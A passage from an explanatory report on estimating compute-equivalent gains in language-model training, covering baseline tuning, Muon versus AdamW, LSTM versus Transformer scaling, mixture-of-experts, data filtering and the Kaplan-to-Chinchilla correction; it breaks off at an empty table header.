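The problem is older than large language models. In 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned the standard LSTM with an automated search and found that it beat newer architectures meant to improve on it. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tested many published modifications of the Transformer in a single codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did help were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase, which suggests that a gain can depend on implementation details. According to Wen and colleagues, a 2021 benchmark of optimizers by Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig found that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speed-ups.

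Even good published settings may not suit a new experiment. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on a recipe from Melis and colleagues that uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent overfitting. They trained a small LSTM on a large sample of web text, where there is little risk of overfitting, and tuned the learning rate both with and without dropout. The final loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. If their LSTM curve holds at such high losses, this difference is worth about 8× in compute. If they had copied the old recipe exactly, their comparison would have credited that 8× to the Transformer.

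### Muon against AdamW

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the most prominent recent challenger to AdamW. Like AdamW, it keeps a running average of the gradients, but it treats the gradients of each weight matrix as a whole. We can write the averaged matrix as

$$M = U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

where the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of the update in each direction. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which makes all the strengths about equal, so a few dominant directions no longer decide the update. It calculates this with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. AdamW still updates the parameters that don't belong to these matrices, such as the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors. In small models these can be the majority. In the smaller language model that Akhtar and colleagues trained, Muon updated only 27 percent of the parameters.

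A 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues claimed that the Muon optimizer gave a consistent 2× gain over AdamW for models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues list eight other optimizers with claimed gains of 2× or more, and they suspect that weak baselines explain many of these claims.

To check, they compared AdamW with ten other optimizers at four model sizes. For AdamW they searched over eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. They changed one setting at a time, kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the settings until no change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, and for six more they retuned only the settings whose best values change with scale. They then fitted curves to the best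 values to predict the settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. When they ran the full search for AdamW at that size, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best it found.

In the search, a baseline can improve considerably even after someone has found a good learning rate. In one example, AdamW started with a loss of 3.298 and kept the same learning rate to the end. A longer warm-up lowered the loss to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it to 3.263. On the small-Transformer curve, that improvement is worth about 1.3× in compute, about as much as Wen and colleagues found for Muon itself. The curve comes from different text, so it is only a rough guide here.

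No optimizer achieved more than about a 1.4× speedup over the tuned baseline. The best ones, including Muon and a related optimizer called SOAP, had their largest speedups at 130 million parameters and only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon averaged 66.98 percent on a set of benchmark questions and AdamW averaged 67.15, so Muon's lower loss did not visibly improve its benchmark score.

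Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, disagree about the larger models. They tuned every optimizer extensively at 190 million parameters, then used theoretical scaling rules to set the learning rate and weight decay for models of up to 1.4 billion. Muon's gain stayed close to 1.4× throughout. When they replaced Muon's scaling rules with a rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion fell below 1.1×. To check the settings for the larger models, they also doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay, and the results were no better.

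A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), again puts the gain from ordinary Muon at about 1.1× for 1.2 billion parameters. It also introduces a version that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant, which gains 1.2× to 1.3×.

| Study | Parameters | How the researchers chose the settings | Muon's gain over AdamW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
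| Liu and colleagues, as Qiu and colleagues report it | 400 million to 1.5 billion | Common settings the same for both optimizers, according to Wen and colleagues | 2× |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Separate searches for each optimizer, then predicted settings at 1.2 billion | 1.3–1.4× at the smallest size, 1.1× at the largest |
| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Separate searches at 190 million, then scaling rules | about 1.4× at every size |
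| Wen and colleagues, 2026 | 1.2 billion | Method and baseline from the 2025 study | 1.1×; 1.2–1.3× for the new version |

Qiu and colleagues suspect that wrong settings at large sizes explain the disagreement at around 1.2 billion parameters. This is possible but not certain, because Wen and colleagues did adjust Muon's learning rate for size, and the two groups also used different text and batch sizes. Muon's gain at about a billion parameters seems to be between 1.1× and 1.4×, and the studies that tuned both methods did not reproduce the 2×.

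Semenov and colleagues also tuned extensively, training about 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 GPU hours, and still arrived at a different ranking. At 720 million parameters, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, both variants of AdamW. In small-batch tests at 124 million parameters, basic Muon did worse than AdamW, while a version with weight decay on all parameters did much better. Anyone giving an estimate for Muon therefore has to specify the version.

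Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size. The most thorough searches by Semenov and colleagues used batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS average out noise well. For larger models, Semenov and colleagues also used lower learning rates, some of which they carried over from smaller models without retuning.

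Evidence from much larger models also favours Muon. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters at Nvidia and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. This casts doubt on an earlier extrapolation by Wen and colleagues, in which Muon falls slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. AdamW got worse with very large batches, while Muon and SOAP could handle batches of up to 100 million tokens. Large batches let a developer spread a run over more chips, so Muon may save time in ways that a count of operations doesn't reflect.

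But Khona and colleagues did not tune each optimizer from scratch at these sizes. They set the learning rates so that all optimizers make updates of similar size, which Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect for Muon. They also describe a rule that raises the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and AdamW's decline could partly reflect how well that rule suits AdamW. The ranking seems solid, but deriving an exact multiplier from it would be risky.

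Several developers have adopted Muon for their main training runs, including those for GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). This is some evidence that the optimizer works at scale, but it doesn't settle whether the gain is 1.1× or 2×, since either would save a large developer a lot of compute.

### When the measure changes the winner

All of these gains are measured in tokens or in the operations of the forward and backward passes, which leaves out Muon's extra matrix multiplications. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work that puts this overhead below 10 percent in a good implementation. Akhtar and colleagues found a much higher overhead with the standard code for a single chip. Muon processed text at 38 and 47 percent of AdamW's speed in their two language models, which have 18 and 34 million parameters. Muon had the lower test loss in every pair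 of runs when both methods trained on the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead on both language models when they trained for the same amount of time. AdamW's lead in final loss on the larger model was small enough to be chance. Akhtar and colleagues warn against applying this result to large models, for which other researchers have reported a much smaller slowdown.

The ranking can also change after pretraining, when developers usually fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* that AdamW produces the better model after fine-tuning if the pretraining data is large enough. Larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter. A multiplier based on pretraining loss could therefore show a gain for Muon that is absent from the fine-tuned model.

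### Does equal tuning favour the familiar method?

Developers of a new method can reply that an equal tuning budget favors the old one. Researchers have used AdamW for years, so someone who lists 20 settings to try for it already knows roughly where the good ones are. For a new optimizer, half the list may be useless.

Akhtar and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer and calculated how much worse a team would do if it could test only a few of them, chosen at random. With AdamW, a team that tested one setting would have a loss, averaged over the training run, 7.5 percent worse than the best available. With Muon, it would be 13.7 percent worse. These gaps shrink to 0.4 and 1.7 percent with five settings, and to 0.1 and 0.7 percent with ten.

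Even the last difference, 0.6 percent, is worth nearly 1.2× in compute at a loss of 3.00 on the small-Transformer curve. This conversion is rough, because Akhtar and colleagues averaged the loss over the run and used different models. Still, it shows that a comparison with ten trials per arm could hide a good part of a real gain. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that an equal number of trials doesn't mean equal coverage of the possible settings.

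The split between model size and data can also favour one method. Qiu and colleagues found that the compute-optimal ratio in their tests was 9.6 tokens per parameter for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon. Their main comparison trained both at 20, which is further from the best ratio for Muon than for AdamW.

The objection doesn't justify leaving the baseline untuned. A better answer is to tune both methods until neither improves, as Wen and colleagues tried to do, instead of stopping both after the same number of trials. They changed one setting at a time, which can miss a better combination of two. If a full search would take too much compute, a team can report the gain after 5, 10 and 20 trials. If the gain is still growing at 20 trials, the estimate is probably too low.

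Which figure to use depends on the question. A forecaster estimating what Muon is worth to the field over several years should use the gain after thorough tuning, because other people will find good settings and publish them. A small laboratory with enough compute for five trial runs should use the gain after five, and it should add the compute for those runs to the total it expects to use.

### Signs of an unreliable estimate

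A single seed is the easiest problem to spot. If a paper reports only one run per method and no figure for the variation between runs, chance could explain a small gain but is unlikely to explain a 3× gain.

Testing at a single scale can also mislead. If Wen and colleagues had stopped at 130 million parameters, they would have credited the best optimizers with a speedup of 1.3× to 1.4× and missed the drop to 1.1× in larger models.

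The source of the learning rate is worth checking, because a default value, or one borrowed from the other arm of the comparison, usually means that nobody looked for a better one. A best value at the edge of the search range is also suspect, since a better one may lie outside it. When Akhtar and colleagues tested a variant of Muon, the best settings in all four tests were the lowest learning rate and the highest weight decay in the search range, so they treat the result with caution. Unequal tuning effort can be just as misleading. In a public contest that counts training steps, AdamW needed 5,625 steps to reach a loss that Muon reached in 3,325, a ratio of 1.7×, but Wen and colleagues describe the AdamW entry as a single run and the Muon entry as tuned.

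Finally, the baseline should do at least as well as published results for the same data, tokenizer and compute. If it does worse, part of the measured gain comes from flaws in the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues could check their Transformer this way, and its scaling exponent of 0.093 lies within the 0.092 to 0.106 range that an earlier study found with the same tokenizer and similar text. But they found very little published work on how LSTMs scale, and they acknowledge that a more extensive search might improve their LSTM baseline and shrink the Transformer's lead.

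## Testing whether a gain grows or shrinks with scale

Wen et al. and Qiu et al. roughly agree about Muon's gain over AdamW in small models but disagree about how the gain changes with compute. Describing that change requires writing the gain as a function f(C) of the old method's compute instead of a single multiplier. Gundlach et al. call this the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) function.

### Parallel and diverging lines

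Subtracting the irreducible loss from the scaling law and taking logarithms gives

$$\log(L-E) = \log A - \alpha \log C.$$

On a log-log plot of loss above the floor against compute, each recipe is a straight line with slope −α. The horizontal distance between the two lines at a given loss gives the gain. Distances on a logarithmic axis represent ratios, so a distance of 0.3 means the old recipe needs 10^0.3, or about twice, the compute to reach that loss.

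If the exponents are equal, the lines are parallel. The distance is then the same at every loss, and one number describes the gain. If the new recipe has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the distance widens as the loss falls. For two recipes with the same floor, the CEG function is

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}.$$

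Suppose the exponents are 0.08 and 0.10. The power of C is then 0.2, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A gain of 2× at 10¹⁸ operations would grow to about 32× at 10²⁴.

If the new recipe has the smaller exponent, the gain shrinks until the lines cross, and beyond that point the old recipe is better. Sometimes one method stops improving at a loss that the other can get below. No amount of compute then lets it catch up, so the function is undefined.

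### The experiment with LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text with the same tokenizer. To make the models larger, they widened them and deepened the Transformers in proportion, but kept the LSTMs at one layer. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every size and had a lower exponent, so the single-layer LSTM was the stronger baseline.

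They searched for the best learning rate at 11 widths. For each architecture, they then fitted a curve of the best rate against the number of parameters and used it to set the rate in the main runs. Every model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual compute-optimal amount. Stopping too early would make the best achievable loss look worse than it is, but continuing too long does no harm because the analysis uses only the lowest loss at each level of compute.

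They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from these lowest losses and fitted straight lines from 10¹⁶ operations upwards.

| Model | Exponent α | Coefficient A | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |
| Older-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |

The older-style Transformer has the normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule of the original 2017 design, and it uses the GeLU activation function instead of the newer SwiGLU. Its line is nearly parallel to the modern one, so Gundlach and colleagues treat those four changes as roughly scale-invariant. They found the same for AdamW and SGD, although the SGD runs were less stable. But even a small difference in slope matters over a large enough range of compute. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, the gain grows by about 10 percent for each tenfold increase in compute,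 so it would double over seven orders of magnitude.

The LSTM's line is much shallower than the Transformer's. In the revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain as 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4.

Most commentators quote the first version, from November 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter gives the two gains as 6.3× and 26×. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, quotes the first version's total gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025. The total for 2023 was 6,930× in the first version and is 3,360× in the revised one. Gundlach and colleagues still give the older figure in their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

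These results also show that the labels for such gains can be confusing. Josephson calls an advance "compute-independent" if its benefits appear in small models and continue or accelerate with scale, and "compute-dependent" if it brings little or no benefit without a lot of compute. He lists the Transformer as compute-dependent. But it gives a gain of several times even in very small models, so by his definition it should be compute-independent, even though its gain clearly depends on scale. His team tested small models itself and relied on published work for the rest of the classification. He acknowledges that the team did not test the advances at many scales, which is the only direct way to measure how a gain changes.

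### How much the third decimal matters

Both gains can be recomputed from the table of fits. A loss of 5.3 is 3.4 above the floor. To reach it, the LSTM needs (39.7/3.4)^(1/0.067) operations, or about 8.5 × 10¹⁵, and the Transformer needs (86.2/3.4)^(1/0.093), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁵, so the gain is about 7×. At a loss of 4.4, the same calculation gives about 25×.

Rounding alone can explain why these gains differ from the published 7.9× and 29×. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.0667, which also rounds to 0.067, the gains would be 8× and 30×. With the coefficients fixed, the gain at a loss of 4.4 could range from 15× to 41× across all the exponents that round to 0.067 and 0.093. So a paper that reports a scale-dependent gain should give its exponents to at least four decimals or publish the fitted curves.

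Both gains require extending one of the fitted lines almost an order of magnitude beyond the data. The fits start at 10¹⁶ operations, but the Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 with about a tenth of that. The largest LSTM used roughly 10¹⁷, but an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ to reach 4.4. Any other choice of loss would also require extending a line, because the Transformer's fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations is 4.70, already below the LSTM's 4.78 at 10¹⁷. Gundlach and colleagues also give a gain of 5.9× at a loss of 5.3, which they read from the individual training curves instead of the fits. The Transformer clearly has a large advantage, but how fast that advantage grows with scale is less certain.

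### Extending the lines to larger models

The fits can be extended to any budget. The table uses the rounded values and gives the gain by both definitions, at the old method's budget and at the new method's.

| Budget in operations | Gain if the LSTM has this budget | Gain if the Transformer has this budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁷ | 14× | 37× |
| 10²⁰ | 94× | 540× |
| 10²³ | 650× | 7,900× |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 7,000× | 220,000× |

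The compute in the last row is close to that of the largest current training runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites 5 × 10²⁶ as the best estimate of the compute that developers use to pretrain frontier models. That is about five billion times the compute of the largest LSTM run in the experiment. Nobody will train an LSTM at that scale to check the result, which changes by a factor of 30 depending on the choice of definition.

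Gundlach and colleagues extended their lines to the frontier budgets of 2023. They combined the result with the gain from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, along with several smaller gains, for a total of 3,360×. They then tested how much the total depends on the 0.026 gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents. When the gap is 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the changed line is anchored at 10¹⁶ operations, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if it isn't.

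The anchor is the point the line turns around when its slope changes. If the exponent changes and the coefficient A stays the same, the line turns around a budget of one operation, sixteen orders of magnitude below the fitted data. Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.0065 then moves its loss at 10¹⁶ operations from 5.3 to 4.5 or 6.2. Both values contradict the experiment, so the range from 17× to 2.16 million× greatly exaggerates the uncertainty. Anchoring the line at 10¹⁶ operations keeps the measured loss and changes only the unmeasured part. The range from 485× to 35,860× is therefore more useful, though it still spans a factor of 74.

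An error of 25 percent in the gap is plausible, even though the statistical error in the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001. Gundlach and colleagues expect the main errors to come from tuning, the choice of floor and the text, which the statistical error doesn't cover. Refitting with floors from 1.6 to 2.2 changed their total much less than changing the exponents did. Tuning is harder to dismiss, because the LSTM's fit covers only about one order of magnitude in compute. If the LSTMs were well tuned at 10¹⁶ operations, but slightly worse settings at 10¹⁷ raised the loss by 0.04 nats, the gap would change by roughly 25 percent. For comparison, removing dropout from a small LSTM improved its loss by 0.6.

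Epoch AI's newsletter criticizes the first version of the paper for "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", because it used LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ operations to estimate gains at up to 10²³. A trend that looks straight between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations may bend at 10²⁰, for example because a single-layer LSTM is a poor design for a large model. The newsletter still takes the experiment as considerable evidence that some gains grow with compute. It also notes that the project had little compute, and the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs.

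### Mixture-of-experts models

A standard, or dense, Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without performing more operations per token. Apart from the LSTM comparison, most of the current dispute over scale-dependent gains concerns these models.

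Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models themselves. They estimated from published work that these models have a gain of 2× or less over dense ones, and they treated that gain as constant across scales. Some of the comparisons they used gave gains slightly below 2×, or well below it. One gave 3×, but its models were not trained with a compute-optimal split between model size and data.

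Forethought argues that this estimate is too low and that the gain grows with compute. It cites two scaling studies, taking a gain of 7× at 10²² operations from one and 20× at 10²⁰ operations from the other.

The 7× comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study by the Chinese company Ant Group. They trained more than 300 models and measured the ratio of operations at equal loss, which is the compute-equivalent gain. They searched for good learning rates and batch sizes separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models, at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. At a fixed number of operations per token, the loss kept falling as they added experts and used a smaller fraction of them, down to 0.8 percent, the lowest they tried. For a given mixture-of-experts design, the gain over a dense model grew with the budget.

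Their formula predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10²² operations for a model that uses about 3 percent of its experts at a time. The published coefficients imply that this gain grows by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows much faster, nearly doubling when the LSTM's budget rises tenfold.

Since 10²² operations is about 30 times the largest budget in the main experiments, Tian and colleagues tested the prediction with two larger models, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. They trained each on a trillion tokens, so the dense model needed about seven times as many operations. The two models reached nearly the same loss, and the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 across benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model.

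This is good support for a gain well above 2×, but it comes from only one pair of models. Tian and colleagues say in one place that the mixture-of-experts model had the lower final loss and in another that it nearly matched the dense model, with a gap of about 0.01. A gap that small can matter in large models. On the small-Transformer curve, 0.01 nats at a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a 1.3× difference in compute. Tian and colleagues also count only theoretical operations, and they note that the saving in training time can differ because of hardware and implementation.

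The 20× figure is Forethought's interpretation of results in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024). Krajewski and colleagues also found that the gap between dense and mixture-of-experts models widens with model size and training budget. Tian and colleagues, whose own gains were usually below 10×, suggest reasons why Krajewski and colleagues found gains above 10×. Krajewski and colleagues used the same hyperparameters in all experiments, while Tian and colleagues tuned theirs for each budget. The basic design in the Krajewski study also used a smaller fraction of the experts, which raises the gain.

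Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite in 2022, that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models fades beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training text, which Clark and colleagues kept fixed. For a given amount of compute, a mixture-of-experts model does best with fewer active parameters and more text than a dense model, so a fixed amount of text probably left the larger mixture-of-experts models undertrained. If this is right, whether the gain appears to grow or shrink depends on how the amount of training text changes with model size.

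Part of the disagreement is about which mixture-of-experts model to measure. Gundlach and colleagues' 2× assumes a constant number of experts. They accept that the gain from newer methods for increasing that number might depend on scale, but say those methods fall outside the period they study. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, also distinguishes cases in which adding experts mainly changes the constant in the scaling law from those in which it changes the exponent. The 2× may be about right for older designs with few experts, but it is probably too low for a recent design with hundreds of small experts. For those recent designs, the 7× from Tian and colleagues is the better starting point because they tuned both kinds of model.

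### Data filtering, a gain that may disappear

Developers usually filter web text and train on the small part that remains. Filtering helps when compute is scarce, because the limited compute goes to better text. But with enough compute, a model will have gone through the filtered text many times and will learn little from another pass.

Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half the text, and the strictest kept 2.1 percent, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of various sizes on each version for many different numbers of steps, then measured the loss on three collections of fairly clean text.

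A model with 15 million parameters did better with each of the four loosest of the five filters than with unfiltered text, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with unfiltered text than with any of the filters, even though the test text resembled what the filters keep. Mohri and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity that lets large ones learn from poor text without disrupting what they learn from good text. They also tested adding documents with the words in random order. These documents hurt the smallest model, but a model with 330 million parameters ended up better with most of the additions than without them.

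How long a model must train before unfiltered text works better than filtered text depends on how much text there is. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens before unfiltered text outperformed text filtered with RefinedWeb, a common filter. It needed about three passes for 2 billion tokens and ten for 10 billion. So with 15 times as much text, the same model had to train on about 150 times as many tokens before unfiltered text was better. Larger models needed fewer passes.

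Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to predict how much compute it would take for the full 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl to beat the data kept by the RefinedWeb filter. They made two projections, one with a fixed number of tokens per parameter and one with four passes through the data. Both gave about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times their figure for current frontier runs. They say filtering should still matter when compute is the limiting factor.

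The small experiments are convincing evidence that a filter's gain can fall below 1×. The 10³⁰ figure is much less certain, because the full collection is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in those experiments. The two projections agree closely, but they use the same measured crossing points, so an error in those would affect both. Both projections also cover dense models trained without synthetic text. Adding synthetic text could increase the supply of clean text and delay the crossing.

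A filter's gain therefore depends on the supply of text as well as on compute. If a developer can find more good text as its budget grows, the gain may not shrink at all. Anyone estimating a filter's gain should report the training compute and how many times each document appeared in training.

### Why the baseline can decide the growth rate

Gundlach and colleagues calculated how fast a developer's methods would appear to improve if it invented nothing new and trained the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year. The compute-equivalent gain would grow by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but would stay at 2× when measured against dense Transformers.

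The published figure of 63 percent a year comes from the diverging lines. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the budget, and frontier budgets have grown by about 4.2× a year. With the rounded exponents, the gain would grow by about 49 percent a year if the LSTM has the frontier budget and 75 percent if the Transformer has it, and the published figure lies between these.

The 0 percent figure depends on the assumption that the gain from mixture-of-experts models is constant. If the gain grows by a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, as the formula from Tian and colleagues implies, the growth rate against dense Transformers is about 16 percent a year, still entirely from larger budgets.

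Either baseline can describe the same models correctly, but only if the forecaster uses it throughout the calculation. With LSTMs as the baseline, the forecaster can multiply 4.2 by 1.63 and say that effective compute grows by about 6.8× a year, but then has to use the LSTM's scaling curve to work out how much the models improve. On the dense Transformer's steeper curve, where the gain is a constant 2×, the correct growth rate is 4.2× a year. Using 6.8× with that curve would count the Transformer's advantage twice.

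The most useful baseline for a new finding is the best recipe developers already use. A large and growing gain over an LSTM is weak evidence of how much the finding adds to a modern Transformer.

### How many scales to test and how far to extrapolate

Detecting a bend in the trend takes at least three scales, because a straight line passes through any two points. Four or five make it easier to tell a bend from noise. The scales should cover at least two orders of magnitude in compute. If each run uses ten times the compute of the one before, testing four scales takes only about 11 percent more compute than testing the largest alone.

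The team should tune both methods at the smallest and largest scales and check the settings at the scales in between. The gain will seem to grow if the baseline becomes less well tuned as the models get larger, and to shrink if the new method does. Qiu and colleagues give the second explanation for the drop in Muon's gain. Repeated runs with different seeds are most useful at the smallest and largest scales, because those points affect the slope most.

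It also helps to fit the gain at the smaller scales, write down a prediction for the largest, and only then train the largest model. Tian and colleagues did something similar when they fitted their formula to gains below 6× and checked it against the higher ones. If the prediction fails, that is a good reason not to extrapolate further.

The wider the range a fit covers, the further it can be trusted beyond that range. Suppose a team measures a gain of 2× at 10¹⁸ operations and 3× at 10²⁰, and each figure could be off by 10 percent. If the trend continues, the gain at 10²² is 4.5×, but it could be as low as 3.3× or as high as 6× if the two errors are in opposite directions. At 10²⁶ the central estimate is 10×, with a range from 5× to 20×. These ranges assume that the trend holds above 10²⁰, where nobody has tested it.

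A reasonable rule is to give a single figure only up to about ten times the largest tested budget, and only if the tests cover at least two orders of magnitude. Beyond that, the team should give two figures, one assuming the trend stops and one assuming it continues. In this example, the estimate for 10²⁶ would be 3× if the gain stops growing at 10²⁰ and about 10× if it keeps growing. Neither figure is a guaranteed minimum, because a gain can also shrink. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is quoted in Epoch AI's newsletter as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer about to commit to a frontier run should therefore run one more test at perhaps a hundredth of the final budget, even if all the smaller tests agree.

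## A worked case: correcting the rule for model size and data

When a finding changes only how developers divide compute between model size and training text, a formula for the loss is enough to estimate its value without new training runs. The best-known case is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule to Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 rule. Estimates of the gain range from 1.6× to more than 10×, even though they all rely on the same few published formulas.

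### The two rules

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters N grows much faster with compute C than the best number of tokens D:

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}.$$

With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, and Kaplan and colleagues concluded that it was most efficient to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

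Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. First, they trained each model size on four amounts of text and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, trained models of many sizes at each one, and found that the loss was always lowest at an intermediate size. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs. The first two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for how the best model size grows with compute, so with ten times the compute, both parameters and tokens should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

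The researchers then trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one at the size their analysis recommended and one at the size given by the older rule. The model at their recommended size did clearly better. In a larger test, Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher than Gopher on a broad exam-style benchmark.

### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through training. A run whose schedule finished lowering the learning rate by that point would have reached a lower loss, so these measurements made short training look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, too small to show how the best split changes at larger scales.

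Later studies put more weight on other causes. Gundlach and colleagues cite Porian and colleagues (2024) and Pearce and Song (2024) for three: the small models, the parameters Kaplan and colleagues didn't count, and the length of the warm-up.

The missing parameters are those in the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because this gave cleaner curves. But a model with 8 layers and a width of 512 has about 25 million parameters by their count and another 26 million in the table. In a model the size of GPT-3, the table is well under 1 percent of the total. Between those two sizes, the partial count grows by about twice the factor that the full count does, which makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with the partial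 count and small models and got exponents close to Kaplan's.

Porian and colleagues reproduced the older rule with a more modern Transformer and then corrected the suspected errors. Counting the compute of the final layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, moved the result towards a constant number of tokens per parameter. They also found that the warm-up, the period in which the learning rate is raised, was too long for small models. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 51-million-parameter model in the example above should train on only about 1 billion tokens, so its run would end before the warm-up did. The long warm-up therefore made small models seem to need more text than they do, which made the need for text seem to grow more slowly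 with scale than it does.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) scrutinized the newer rule in a similar way. It changed parts of the original analysis and found the recommendation robust to those changes.

### Deriving the gain

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Gundlach and colleagues assume this formula is correct and ask how much compute the better rule needs to match the loss the older rule reaches with compute C.

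They write the older rule as

$$N = 3.6\times10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6\times10^{4}\,C^{0.27}.$$

For a budget of 10²³ operations, this gives 222 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens. The size term is 0.056 and the data term is 0.371, which brings the loss to 2.117.

The best split is the one that minimizes L while 6ND stays equal to C. It has

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad G=\left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

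or 14.6 billion parameters and 1.14 trillion tokens at the same budget. The loss is 2.005.

With the best split, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), or C^(−0.154). This excess loss is 0.427 under the older rule and 0.315 with the best split. The compute gain is the ratio of the two raised to the power 1/0.154, or (0.427/0.315)^6.5 ≈ 7.3×. The better rule would reach the older rule's total loss of 2.117 with about 1.4 × 10²² operations.

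Doing the same for any budget gives the closed form that Gundlach and colleagues publish:

$$M(C) = 1.85\times10^{-20}\; C\left(\frac{28{,}737.9}{C^{0.2482}}+\frac{20.337}{C^{0.0756}}\right)^{6.512}.$$

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with corrected constants, which the next part explains.

| Budget in operations | Parameters, older rule | Tokens, older rule | Gain, published constants | Gain, corrected constants |
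| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
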